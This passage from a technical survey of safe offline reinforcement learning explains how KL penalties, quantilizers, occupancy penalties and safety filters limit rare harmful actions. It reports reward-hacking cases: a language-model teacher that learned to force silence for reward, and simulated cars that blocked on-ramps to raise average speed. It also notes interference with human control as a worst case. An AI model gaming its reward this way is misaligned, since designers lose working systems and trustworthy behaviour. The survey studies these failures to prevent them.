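| ICSDICE | The same, plus weaker trips that may break the rules | 0.425 |
| SMODICE | The same, plus weaker trips that may break the rules | 0.379 |

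Because the methods score danger on different scales, the test marks the highest-scoring 15% of the map as unsafe for each one. The overlap therefore measures how well a method ranks places by danger, but not how well it estimates the size of the dangerous area. A planner using the learned maps spent 4.2% to 9.3% of its time inside obstacles with CF-KKT and 14.0% to 20.9% with ICSDICE. With the true map, the same planner spent up to 6% of its time in violation because it cut corners.

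On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 34.6% to 96.8% relative to ICSDICE. For a four-legged robot, violating steps per thousand fell from 87.5 with ICSDICE to 2.8 with CF-KKT. In a version with a blocked area, they fell from 82.3 to 15.3. That is a large reduction, but 15 steps per thousand in a forbidden area is still a failure if the area contains people.

The method's weak point is its assumption about experts. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues gave the method the form of the constraint (a wall at an unknown position) and a single expert demonstration. It placed one wall at −2.98 when the true position was −3. On another robot, whose demonstrations were further from optimal, it placed a wall at −2.05 when the true position was also −3, an error on the careful side. The method cannot distinguish a rule from a habit. A driver who leaves a 50-metre gap out of preference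 would teach it that 40 metres is forbidden, and a tailgater would teach it that following closely is fine. The method also requires a known, differentiable reward function and a learned model that stays accurate slightly beyond what the experts did.

### A few trips that someone marked as bad

Sometimes examples of bad behavior exist, but nobody can say which steps were at fault. A police force, for instance, has recordings of drivers who ran red lights, and a car maker has a large archive of fast, skilled driving of mixed safety. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns from two such collections, with no cost or reward on any step.

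OSIL trains a network that gives each step a cost between 0 and 1. It compares short stretches of a bad trip and an archive trip, adds up their discounted costs C_bad and C_archive, and models the probability that the bad trip is the costlier one as

exp(C_bad) / (exp(C_bad) + exp(C_archive))

Training pushes this probability toward 1. Some archive trips are as bad, so the label is sometimes wrong. But the archive is safer on average, which is enough for the network to learn what the bad trips have in common. An additional loss gives neighbouring steps of the same trip similar representations, and removing it produced policies with higher safety costs.

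The policy then minimizes a cloning loss on the archive plus α times the estimated long-run cost of its own actions. This resembles TD3+BC with a cost critic in place of the reward critic. Here, staying close to the archive replaces the missing reward signal, and safety comes entirely from the learned cost. Burnwal and colleagues prove that the policy's return is at least the archive's return minus a term that grows with the square root of the largest KL divergence between the policy and the archive's behavior. The weight α adjusts automatically, rising when the policy's actions have a higher estimated cost than the logged ones.

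Burnwal and colleagues report that their method, OSIL, achieved nearly 2.8 times better safety than the best competing method on six DSRL tasks, with five training runs each. SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same problem, did about as badly as plain cloning in most tasks. In a test on one navigation task with between 5 and 50 bad trajectories, OSIL's performance declined gradually with fewer examples but stayed ahead of the other methods throughout.

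On Burnwal and colleagues' cost scale, zero is the cost of a CDT policy trained with full reward and cost labels. OSIL came close to that level, but this does not establish that its cost is under any particular limit. In the FOCAL experiments, CDT exceeded its limit on 16 of 26 tasks, including one of the speed-limit tasks that Burnwal and colleagues used.

OSIL also requires bad examples that cover the relevant hazards and an archive made up mostly of high-reward trips. If the bad examples show only cars running red lights, nothing trains the network to assign a cost to tailgating. If tailgating is also common in the archive, the cloning term would train the car to tailgate.

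## The view that a penalty for departing from the data gives weak protection

Suppose that a log comes from a trusted driver who never tailgates and has a serious accident about once in a million trips. The log almost certainly contains no accident, so there is none to label with a cost. A policy that stays close to this driver is meant to keep accidents about as rare. Whether it does depends on how the penalty measures closeness, and the KL divergence, one of the most common measures, allows rare events to become much more frequent.

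### What a limit on KL divergence allows

Let p be the probability of an accident on a trip under the reference policy, meaning the policy that the penalty compares the learned one with. Let q be the probability under the learned policy. Suppose that the KL divergence of the learned policy from the reference, added up over the whole trip, is at most B nats. Sorting all possible trips into two groups, with and without an accident, can only lower the divergence, so

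q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B

If p is zero, the left side is infinite unless q is zero too. A finite KL divergence therefore keeps impossible events impossible, which is a real guarantee. But if p is merely small, it enters only through its logarithm, and ln(1,000,000) is just 13.8. Solving for the largest q gives:

| Probability under the reference | Budget of 0.1 nats | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
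|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

With a budget of 1 nat, the probability of the one-in-a-million accident can rise to 9.5%, which is 95,000 times higher. With a driver who is a thousand times safer, the limit is still 5.9%.

These figures are worst cases. A policy reaches them by making every trip with the event more frequent by one common factor and every other trip less frequent by another. The policy may not have that much control when the event depends partly on chance, such as whether a truck is coming. It also needs an incentive to use the budget, which it has if the reward or a faulty value estimate favors the event.

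Most methods penalize departure from the data with a coefficient α instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Under a KL penalty, the exponential reweighting multiplies the odds of an event by exp(gap/α), where the gap is the event's advantage in reward. If that advantage is 13.8 times α, the probability of a one-in-a-million event rises to about one half.

A limit on the divergence at each decision can also look stricter than it is. The divergence over a trip is the expected sum of the divergences at each decision, so a car that makes 1,000 decisions and departs from the data by 0.01 nats at each has a total divergence of 10 nats. That is enough to raise the probability of the one-in-a-million accident to 76%.

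### Limiting the ratio instead

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design that avoids this problem, called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction f, keeping the reference's proportions within that fraction. No action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference. The expected amount of any harm, known or unknown, is therefore at most 1/f times what it was under the reference, as long as the measure of harm is never negative. The limit is ten times the reference's expected harm at f = 0.1 and a hundred times at f = 0.01.

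If an accident happens on one in a million trips under the reference policy, a 0.1-quantilizer over whole trips has it on at most one in 100,000. When there are many trips to choose from, the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Another policy with a KL limit of 2.3 nats could have the accident on 20% of trips. This is because a KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, whereas a quantilizer restricts the ratio itself.

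A quantilizer is less useful when the dangerous action is fairly common. At the blind bend, the driver pulled out on 1% of visits, and the false value estimate ranks pulling out first. A 0.1-quantilizer pulls out on 10% of visits and tailgates on the rest. A 0.01-quantilizer always pulls out. Dropping back has the lowest estimate, so a quantilizer does it only when f is above 0.8.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee for the case where the measured reward omits part of what the designer wants. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least −k under the demonstrations, then the quantilizer's true reward is at least its measured reward minus k/f, and no other strategy with the same largest ratio has a better worst case. If the measured reward can also underestimate performance without limit, only pure imitation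 keeps a guarantee.

Carey tested the idea on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, a simulated hopper earned reward for leaning forward, though its true score depended on how far and how long it hopped. The quantilizers cloned the best-scoring demonstrations, much as a learner can clone only the low-cost trips in a log. On all three tasks, they did better than agents that maximized the faulty reward, but on two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The strictest quantilizer, with f at 0.01, clearly beat imitation on the hopper, but Taylor's guarantee didn't cover that task. The guarantee covered only a pinball game, where quantilizing did not help.

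The factor 1/f also compounds if the quantilizer draws a new action at every decision. If an accident requires six unlikely actions in a row, a factor of ten for each action makes the accident up to a million times as likely. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that they depend strongly on how the designer specifies the reference.

### When the reference is only a model of the driver

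All these limits compare the learned policy with the trusted driver, but nobody has the driver's exact probabilities, so the designer fits a model to the log and measures closeness to that model instead. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this substitution can remove most of the protection, even when the model is very good.

They first point out that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other. Their example uses a single yes-or-no choice. The trusted policy never chooses yes, the model chooses yes with probability ε/2 for some small ε, and the learned policy copies the model exactly. The trusted policy's divergence from the model is then less than ε, and the learned policy's is zero. But the learned policy's divergence from the trusted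 policy is infinite, because the learned policy sometimes chooses yes and the trusted policy never does.

In the car example, suppose ε is 0.01. The driver never pulls out at the bend, but the model gives pulling out a probability of 0.5%. The model still fits almost perfectly, since the driver's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. Yet a policy with a budget of 1 nat relative to the model could pull out on about 30% of visits. The usual training of such models produces this error because it penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to something the driver did, but very little for giving a small probability to something the driver never does.

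More data strengthens the protection slowly. If the driver passes the bend n times without pulling out, a Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior puts the chance of pulling out on the next visit at 1/(n + 2). After a thousand visits that chance is about 1 in 1,000, and a policy with a budget of 1 nat could pull out on up to 22% of visits. After a million visits it is about 1 in a million, and the policy could still pull out on up to 9.5%.

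### Theorem 1 and the unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem extends this argument to situations that have never occurred before. It is about an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, which predicts a person's actions by averaging the predictions of every possible program. A program of length n bits starts with weight 2^(-n), so shorter programs count for more, and the weights then shift toward programs that predicted the past well.

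Now let E be an event that has not yet happened, and suppose that a learner wants to maximize some measure of reward, U. The theorem holds that after E there is a policy with nearly the highest possible U whose divergence from the imitator is small. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the average and write a variant that behaves identically until E happens, and then maximizes U.
2. The variant is longer by Δ bits, the space needed to describe E, U and the target value, plus a small constant. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
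3. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can change their relative weights.
4. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that maximize U. A policy that does the same therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69 · Δ nats.

If Δ were 20 bits, this would be 13.9 nats, enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. For the car, E could be the first trip after the odometer passes 100,000 kilometres. If the log ends before that point, we can't rule out that the driver behaves differently afterward. The learner can also imitate the driver perfectly until E, which uses none of its budget, and then use all of it.

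More training data does not change Δ directly. Its only effect is that more of the simple events have already occurred, so the simplest event still to come is more complex. Cohen and colleagues show that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the budget a designer could safely allow hardly increases.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the high-reward policy is harmful in advanced systems. They reason that maximizing a flawed reward tends to have bad results, which in the worst case include interference with human control. The proof also relies on an idealized imitator that no computer can run. The problem isn't specific to that imitator, though, because a careful predictor should still give some probability to simple behavior in a new situation, and a reward-seeking learner can exploit this.

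Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that a different distance would be better. A total variation limit of 0.1 allows an event's probability to rise from zero to 10%. They prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

### The silent teacher

To test whether a real model has this weakness, Cohen and colleagues trained a language-model agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the reference policy. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

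The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation, and gradually raised the budget to 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral, which earns 0.5, and silence makes room for many replies. The teacher used most of the budget in the first few turns. Once the conversation was silent, the reference model predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also used part of the budget to switch once from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the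 budget was too small to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but the teacher moved toward the same strategy with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts and choose which was better and which was more complex and unpredictable. The table shows how often it chose the transcript from the policy with the larger budget, treating the reference model as having a budget of zero.

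| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of at most about five points. The researchers estimate that a real teacher would behave this way in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations. If so, since e^10 is about 22,000, the policy was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned from, while staying within 10 nats of the model. The estimate is a guess about the training data, which they did not measure.

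In a further test, they doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the same total budget, which halved the divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that the behavior is similar.

The experiment is small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had not learned to earn enough reward. The agent's unhelpful silence is also far from a catastrophe. They point out that the result does not confirm the part of the theory that links maximal reward to simple behavior, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The result does support the claim that an optimizer can find simple behavior that the reference model rarely produces, and push the conversation into it with only a small penalty.

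### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference as a remedy. Their pessimistic imitator uses only the most plausible programs that might describe the trusted person, instead of averaging over all of them. It ranks the programs from highest to lowest weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a chosen fraction of the combined weight of that program and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept programs gives it.

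Suppose that three programs remain at the bend:

| Program | Dropping back | Tailgating | Pulling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Second | 24.9% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Third | 18% | 80% | 2% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 18% | 75% | 0% |

The imitator's probabilities sum to 93%, and on the remaining 7% of visits it asks a person for help. If the trusted person's true policy is among the kept programs, the imitator never gives an action more probability than that person would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues show that the true policy stays among the kept programs with probability at least 1 − δ if the chosen fraction is small enough. They also show that the cubes of the help probabilities have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking for help goes to zero.

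The method has no practical version yet. Cohen and colleagues mention that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss an important possibility. The method also does not solve the first problem. If the trusted driver's true accident rate is one in a million trips, a KL budget of 1 nat still allows an accident rate of 9.5%, however closely the reference matches the driver.

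### Which parts apply to offline methods

Cohen and colleagues studied agents that learn by acting, so applying their results to offline learning is an inference. But KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality in any setting, so that problem applies directly. If BRAC's model of the behavior policy assigns 0.5% probability to an action the driver never takes, a KL penalty treats the action as rare but permitted. Batch-constrained Q-learning has a similar weakness, since its generative model can also propose such an action.

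Theorem 1 applies only loosely here. A neural network fitted to steering angles is not an average over all programs, and a driving policy that sees only the current state can't easily wait for a chosen moment. An offline learner also doesn't discover rewards by trying actions, so it can use the gap between the driver and the model only where its value estimates favor the action, whether or not they are correct. The estimate of 9 for pulling out at the bend would be enough for it to use the gap there.

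The fitted model can also fail in the opposite way. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, examined the most common choice, a network that outputs a bell curve over actions. The curve's width shrank toward zero away from the demonstrations, so the model was most certain where it had the least data. If two curves have the same width σ and their centres differ by m, the KL divergence between them is m²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.5 on the steering scale gives a divergence of 3.1 nats at a width of 0.2 and 312 nats at a width of 0.02.

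Where the behavior model has no data, an enormous penalty pulls the policy toward whatever action the model predicts. Setting a minimum width for the model's predicted distribution keeps the penalty from exploding but doesn't correct the prediction. Rudner and colleagues got better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. Their tests used demonstrations to speed up learning that continued online, but they name BRAC among the methods that fit the behavior policy with the kind of model they replaced.

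A fitted reference model can therefore make a KL penalty too weak or too strong in the same unfamiliar state, depending on the type of model. Methods that clone the logged actions directly, such as TD3+BC, avoid a separate reference model. But Fukazawa and colleagues' bound implies that, with a cloning term, events that are impossible under the driver's policy stay impossible only if the learned policy matches it exactly.

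### Errors in the reward with heavy tails

The discussion so far holds the reward fixed and covers how often a rare event can occur. The size of the error in the reward matters too, because an extreme error can raise the measured reward by more than the penalty even if it seldom occurs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a learned reward while penalizing its KL divergence from a base model. They write the measured reward U as the true utility V plus an error X.

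The result depends on how quickly extreme values in the distribution become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed reward, Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. As t grows, the change affects a smaller share of outcomes, and the KL divergence approaches zero.

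To see the numbers, take c = 10, so that the average reward rises by at least about 10. Compare a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e^(−t):

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

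When the reward has a heavy tail, a policy that behaves like the base model on all but one in 100,000 attempts gains as much measured reward as a large improvement would. If the high rewards come from error in the reward measure, the true utility stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same problem affects a penalty on the states a policy visits instead of its actions.

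They prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility. Both conditions matter. In one of their counterexamples, errors average zero at every level of true utility but occur only for mediocre answers, so selecting ever more strictly for measured reward leads to mediocre answers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or generated texts. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, and a policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.03 in average reward. They could not search every possible text, and they expect that future rewards may have heavier tails, as financial returns do. A bounded reward removes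 the problem, but a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to avoid a very large loss.

For offline learning, this suggests checking the tails of the value estimates as well as those of the recorded rewards. This is again an inference, because the theorem for policies requires each action to have a fixed outcome, as when a language model adds a word to a text, whereas in traffic the same action can have different outcomes. At a single decision, however, a learner that relies on a value estimate is in the same position as one that relies on a reward. If errors in that estimate have a heavy tail across actions, a small KL divergence won't prevent the learner from exploiting them.

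### A stricter divergence

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) accepts Kwa and colleagues' result and replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by an order a:

D = ln(average over the reference's actions of (π/β)^a) / (a − 1)

As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to actions whose probability has grown most, and as a goes to infinity only the largest ratio counts, as in a quantilizer. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the reference, the limits are:

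| Order | Budget of 0.1 | Budget of 1 | Budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 (KL) | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 0.13% | 15% |
| Infinite (largest ratio) | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

The paper proves that with an order above 1, a fixed budget prevents measured reward from growing without limit, provided that the rewards have sub-Weibull tails. These tails can be heavier than exponential, but they exclude power laws such as the 1/t³ in the example above.

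Conservative Q-learning implicitly penalizes the χ² divergence, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²). This is consistent with the smaller share of pulling out that the χ² penalty allowed at the bend. The advantage disappears if the value of the rare action is high enough to outweigh the larger penalty, and it depends on the log accurately reflecting how rare the action is.

### How language-model training uses the penalty now

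KL penalties are still standard in training language models, but their purpose isn't always to keep the model close to a trusted policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the penalty in RLHF as a way to keep the model where the learned reward is reliable. The guarantee for events with zero probability helps little here, since language models usually give every token some probability, though the probability of a whole text can be extremely small.

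*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a penalty for departing from a baseline policy and a limit on how much the policy changes in each update, which the algorithm PPO imposes. Limiting each update keeps training stable, but it does not keep the final policy near the starting one, because small changes in the same direction add up.

Engineers also replace the reference as training proceeds. *ARMOR* (2026) tested KL penalties on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had begun to get worse with further training. The reference was the best version of the model so far, because using the original model led to rapid deterioration. Even so, the penalty did not keep training stable while still improving the model, and at a very high weight it discouraged all changes alike. If the reference was itself trained on reward, the penalty also keeps the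 model close to any harmful shortcuts the reference had learned.

A fixed reference can also hold a policy back when it becomes safer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as a choice between good and bad answers under noisy rewards. In the simplest version of the model, the penalty pulls the policy's odds of a bad answer toward the reference's odds, at a rate proportional to the difference between their logarithms. If the reference gives a bad answer 10% of the time and the policy has improved to 2%, the penalty pushes the policy back toward 10%.

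Reversing the direction of the divergence, so that it averages over the reference's choices as cloning does, doesn't remove the weakness. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies language models that settle on a single problem-solving strategy during training. It proves that under the reversed penalty, the strategy with the highest reward takes at least a share 1 − ε of attempts if

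reward gap / penalty weight ≥ (1 − reference's share of that strategy) / ε

With the reversed penalty, a strategy reaches a 95% share once its reward gap is about 20 times the penalty weight, whether the reference used it on 1% of attempts or on one in a million. With the usual direction, the required gap is 7.5 times the weight at 1% and 16.8 times at one in a million. The reversed penalty therefore requires a larger gap, but it barely distinguishes an uncommon strategy from one that the reference practically never used.

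## Whether the protection holds in unfamiliar states and new tasks

A closeness penalty, whichever divergence it uses, compares the learned policy with the behavior policy at the states in the log. TD3+BC, for example, averages its squared distance over logged records. That average leaves out states the driver never reached, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain the policy's actions there. If the driver always kept to the middle of the lane, the log doesn't show a car with two wheels on the verge or how to steer it back. A policy can match this driver almost perfectly in training and still have no sensible action in that state.

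### How small errors lead away from the log

Suppose the car has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a state unlike any in the log. At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps take under two minutes of driving. The chance of entering such a state at least once in that time is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If the chance per step were 0.01%, the chance over 1,000 steps would still be about 9.5%.

The consequences depend on what the car does next. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recall a result from the theory of imitation learning. Even if every label in the log is the optimal action, the error bound for a cloned policy grows at best with the square of the trip length H. If the learner also gets correct labels for the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only in proportion to H. Training on the log guarantees a low error rate only for states like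 the logged ones. One mistake can take the car outside them, where it may go on making mistakes until the trip ends. The car has H chances to make that first mistake, and each can lead to up to H more.

The table works this out for an error rate of 0.1% per step.

| Steps in the trip | Chance of having left the log | Expected mistakes if the car never gets back | Expected mistakes if the error rate is 0.1% everywhere |
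|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |

The third column shows the worst case. If a car that strayed had a 10% chance per step of returning to familiar states, it would spend only about 1% of a long trip in unfamiliar ones. Levine and colleagues also point out that the argument is about cloning, and they offer it as a warning for offline reinforcement learning, not as a theorem about it.

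Policies trained with offline reinforcement learning also drift because they are meant to do better than the log. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that a policy that differs from the behavior policy and improves on it must also visit a different distribution of states. This applies to safety improvements too. A habitual tailgater's log has few records at a gap of 40 metres, so a policy that learns to drop back enters less familiar states.

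Pessimism over long horizons offers partial protection, because a learner with the survival instinct avoids actions that lead toward the edge of the logged data and so is less likely to leave it. But the instinct does little once the learner is already outside the data, for example when a gust of wind has pushed a car onto the verge. If the learner rates all unfamiliar states equally low, its value estimates don't indicate which actions lead back.

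### Limiting where the policy goes

Another approach penalizes differences in the states a policy visits as well as in the actions it takes there. Its best evidence comes from research on reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the stated reward but badly on what the designer wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines correlated proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

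One test setting is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two go together in normal traffic. But when the automated cars were trained to maximize average speed, they learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely and average speed rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

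Their guarantee uses the occupancy measure, or how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the change in average reward relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence compares the two policies' occupancy measures. With r = 0.8 and a divergence of 1, the square root in the bound is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but with r = 0.3 the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so at r = 0.8 the bound guarantees a true gain only when the proxy gain is more than 60% of this maximum. The theorem also requires the policy to visit only state-action pairs that the base policy also visits, the same support condition as in offline learning.

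Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a bound. In a simplified case of insulin dosing, a doctor's doses vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, and a policy gives 0.02 units less each time. The KL divergence is only 0.005 nats per dose, but after 1,000 doses the patient has received 20 units less, while the standard deviation of the doctor's own totals is only about 6 units. In the glucose simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues used, where the proxy reward emphasized the price of insulin, a policy whose doses stayed close to the base policy's still took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

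The ORPO method trains a discriminator network to tell the learned policy's state-action pairs from the base policy's. The discriminator's output estimates how much more often the learned policy produces each pair than the base policy does, and the learner subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. In the pandemic setting, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy reward leaves out their political cost. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes and can also earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

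| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |
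| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalties on actions prevented the collapse in every setting, but in the glucose and pandemic settings they left the policy performing about as well as it did at the start. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the possible improvement on glucose and 84% in traffic, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. A chatbot that gives a single reply has no later states, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and only the choice of divergence matters. In that setting, χ² was slightly better than KL.

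These are best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight using the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy can't observe. They also describe their setting as fundamentally different from offline learning, which they leave to future work. Their policies train in a simulator with a wrong reward, while the problem for offline policies is missing data. The reasoning about states applies to both settings, but the method does not transfer directly, because the discriminator needs new trajectories from the current policy. An offline learner has to estimate occupancy ratios from logged data alone, as COptiDICE does.

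### Steering back toward familiar states

Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like conservative Q-learning offer little help once the agent is in an unfamiliar state. Earlier corrections had drawbacks of their own. SDC forces the next state to follow the same distribution as under the behavior policy, which can rule out better routes, and OSR and SCAS depend on separately trained models of the environment. Their own method, DASP, only asks that the next state be common in the log. Its training works like this:

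1. Add random noise to a logged state, which for the car could mean moving it half a metre toward the verge.
2. Let the policy propose an action there.
3. Predict the next state and estimate how densely the log covers it. One compact generative model does both.
4. Add this density score, multiplied by a weight, to the value that the policy maximizes. A cap on the score stops the policy from seeking out the most typical states once the density is high enough.

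The policy is thus trained to recover from artificial displacements. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on medium-quality logs of three simulated robots, then pushed the robots with external forces. The table gives normalized scores before and after the largest pushes. The RORL method smooths its policy and value estimates around logged states.

| Robot | RORL | SDC | OSR | DASP |
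|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 66.8 → 35.4 | 47.1 → 34.0 | 67.1 → 50.8 | 70.4 → 54.6 |
| Hopper | 104.8 → 82.1 | 91.3 → 75.5 | 105.5 → 94.7 | 108.6 → 89.5 |
| Walker | 102.4 → 71.8 | 81.1 → 65.3 | 102.0 → 88.6 | 108.6 → 89.1 |

OSR and DASP, which both train the policy to recover, lost 10% to 24% of their scores, while RORL lost 22% to 47%. DASP lost 18% on both the hopper and the walker, where OSR lost 10% and 13%, so DASP is not clearly more robust than OSR. Jiang and colleagues report smaller losses for DASP, but those percentages don't match the scores without pushes elsewhere in their paper.

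They call the dense regions of the log "safe", but they measure return, not harm. For a robot that must not fall over, high return and avoiding harm probably go together. But the densest states in the tailgater's log are those just behind the tractor's bumper, so a density correction would steer the car back there after every disturbance. The correction helps with drift only to the extent that the log's usual states are good ones.

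### Filters that check each action

A safety filter works while the car is driving. It leaves the policy alone until a proposed action would break a safety condition, then makes the smallest change that satisfies it. Many filters use a control barrier function, a function B of the state that is at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter requires

rate of change of B + κ · B ≥ 0

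with κ a positive constant, so B may fall quickly when it is large and not at all when it reaches zero. Let B be the gap to the tractor minus 10 metres, let κ be 0.5 per second, and let the car control its speed directly. At a gap of 30 metres, the car may close in at up to 10 metres per second, at 14 metres only at 2, and at 10 metres not at all. A cloned tailgater closing at 6 metres per second proceeds unchanged until the gap is 22 metres, after which the filter slows it down.

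This B does not account for braking distance, and writing a good one by hand for a complicated machine is hard. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) learns one from a log. It starts from a margin function that is negative in unsafe states, and trains B so that no state counts as safer than the best next state in the log. Like FISOR, it reasons backward using an expectile over logged transitions, but with the sign reversed. A second network learns how the state responds to control, and only the run-time filter uses it.

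Their main test was a simulated ground vehicle that must avoid an obstacle, with 500 test episodes and five training runs.

| Method | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 48.9% | 20.5 |
| COptiDICE | 68.9% | 15.3 |
| FISOR | 95.8% | 52.3 |
| Cloning with V-OCBF filter | 98.3% | 54.9 |
| The same filter, given the true dynamics | 99.5% | 55.9 |
| Cloning with a barrier trained through learned dynamics | 94.6% | 46.4 |

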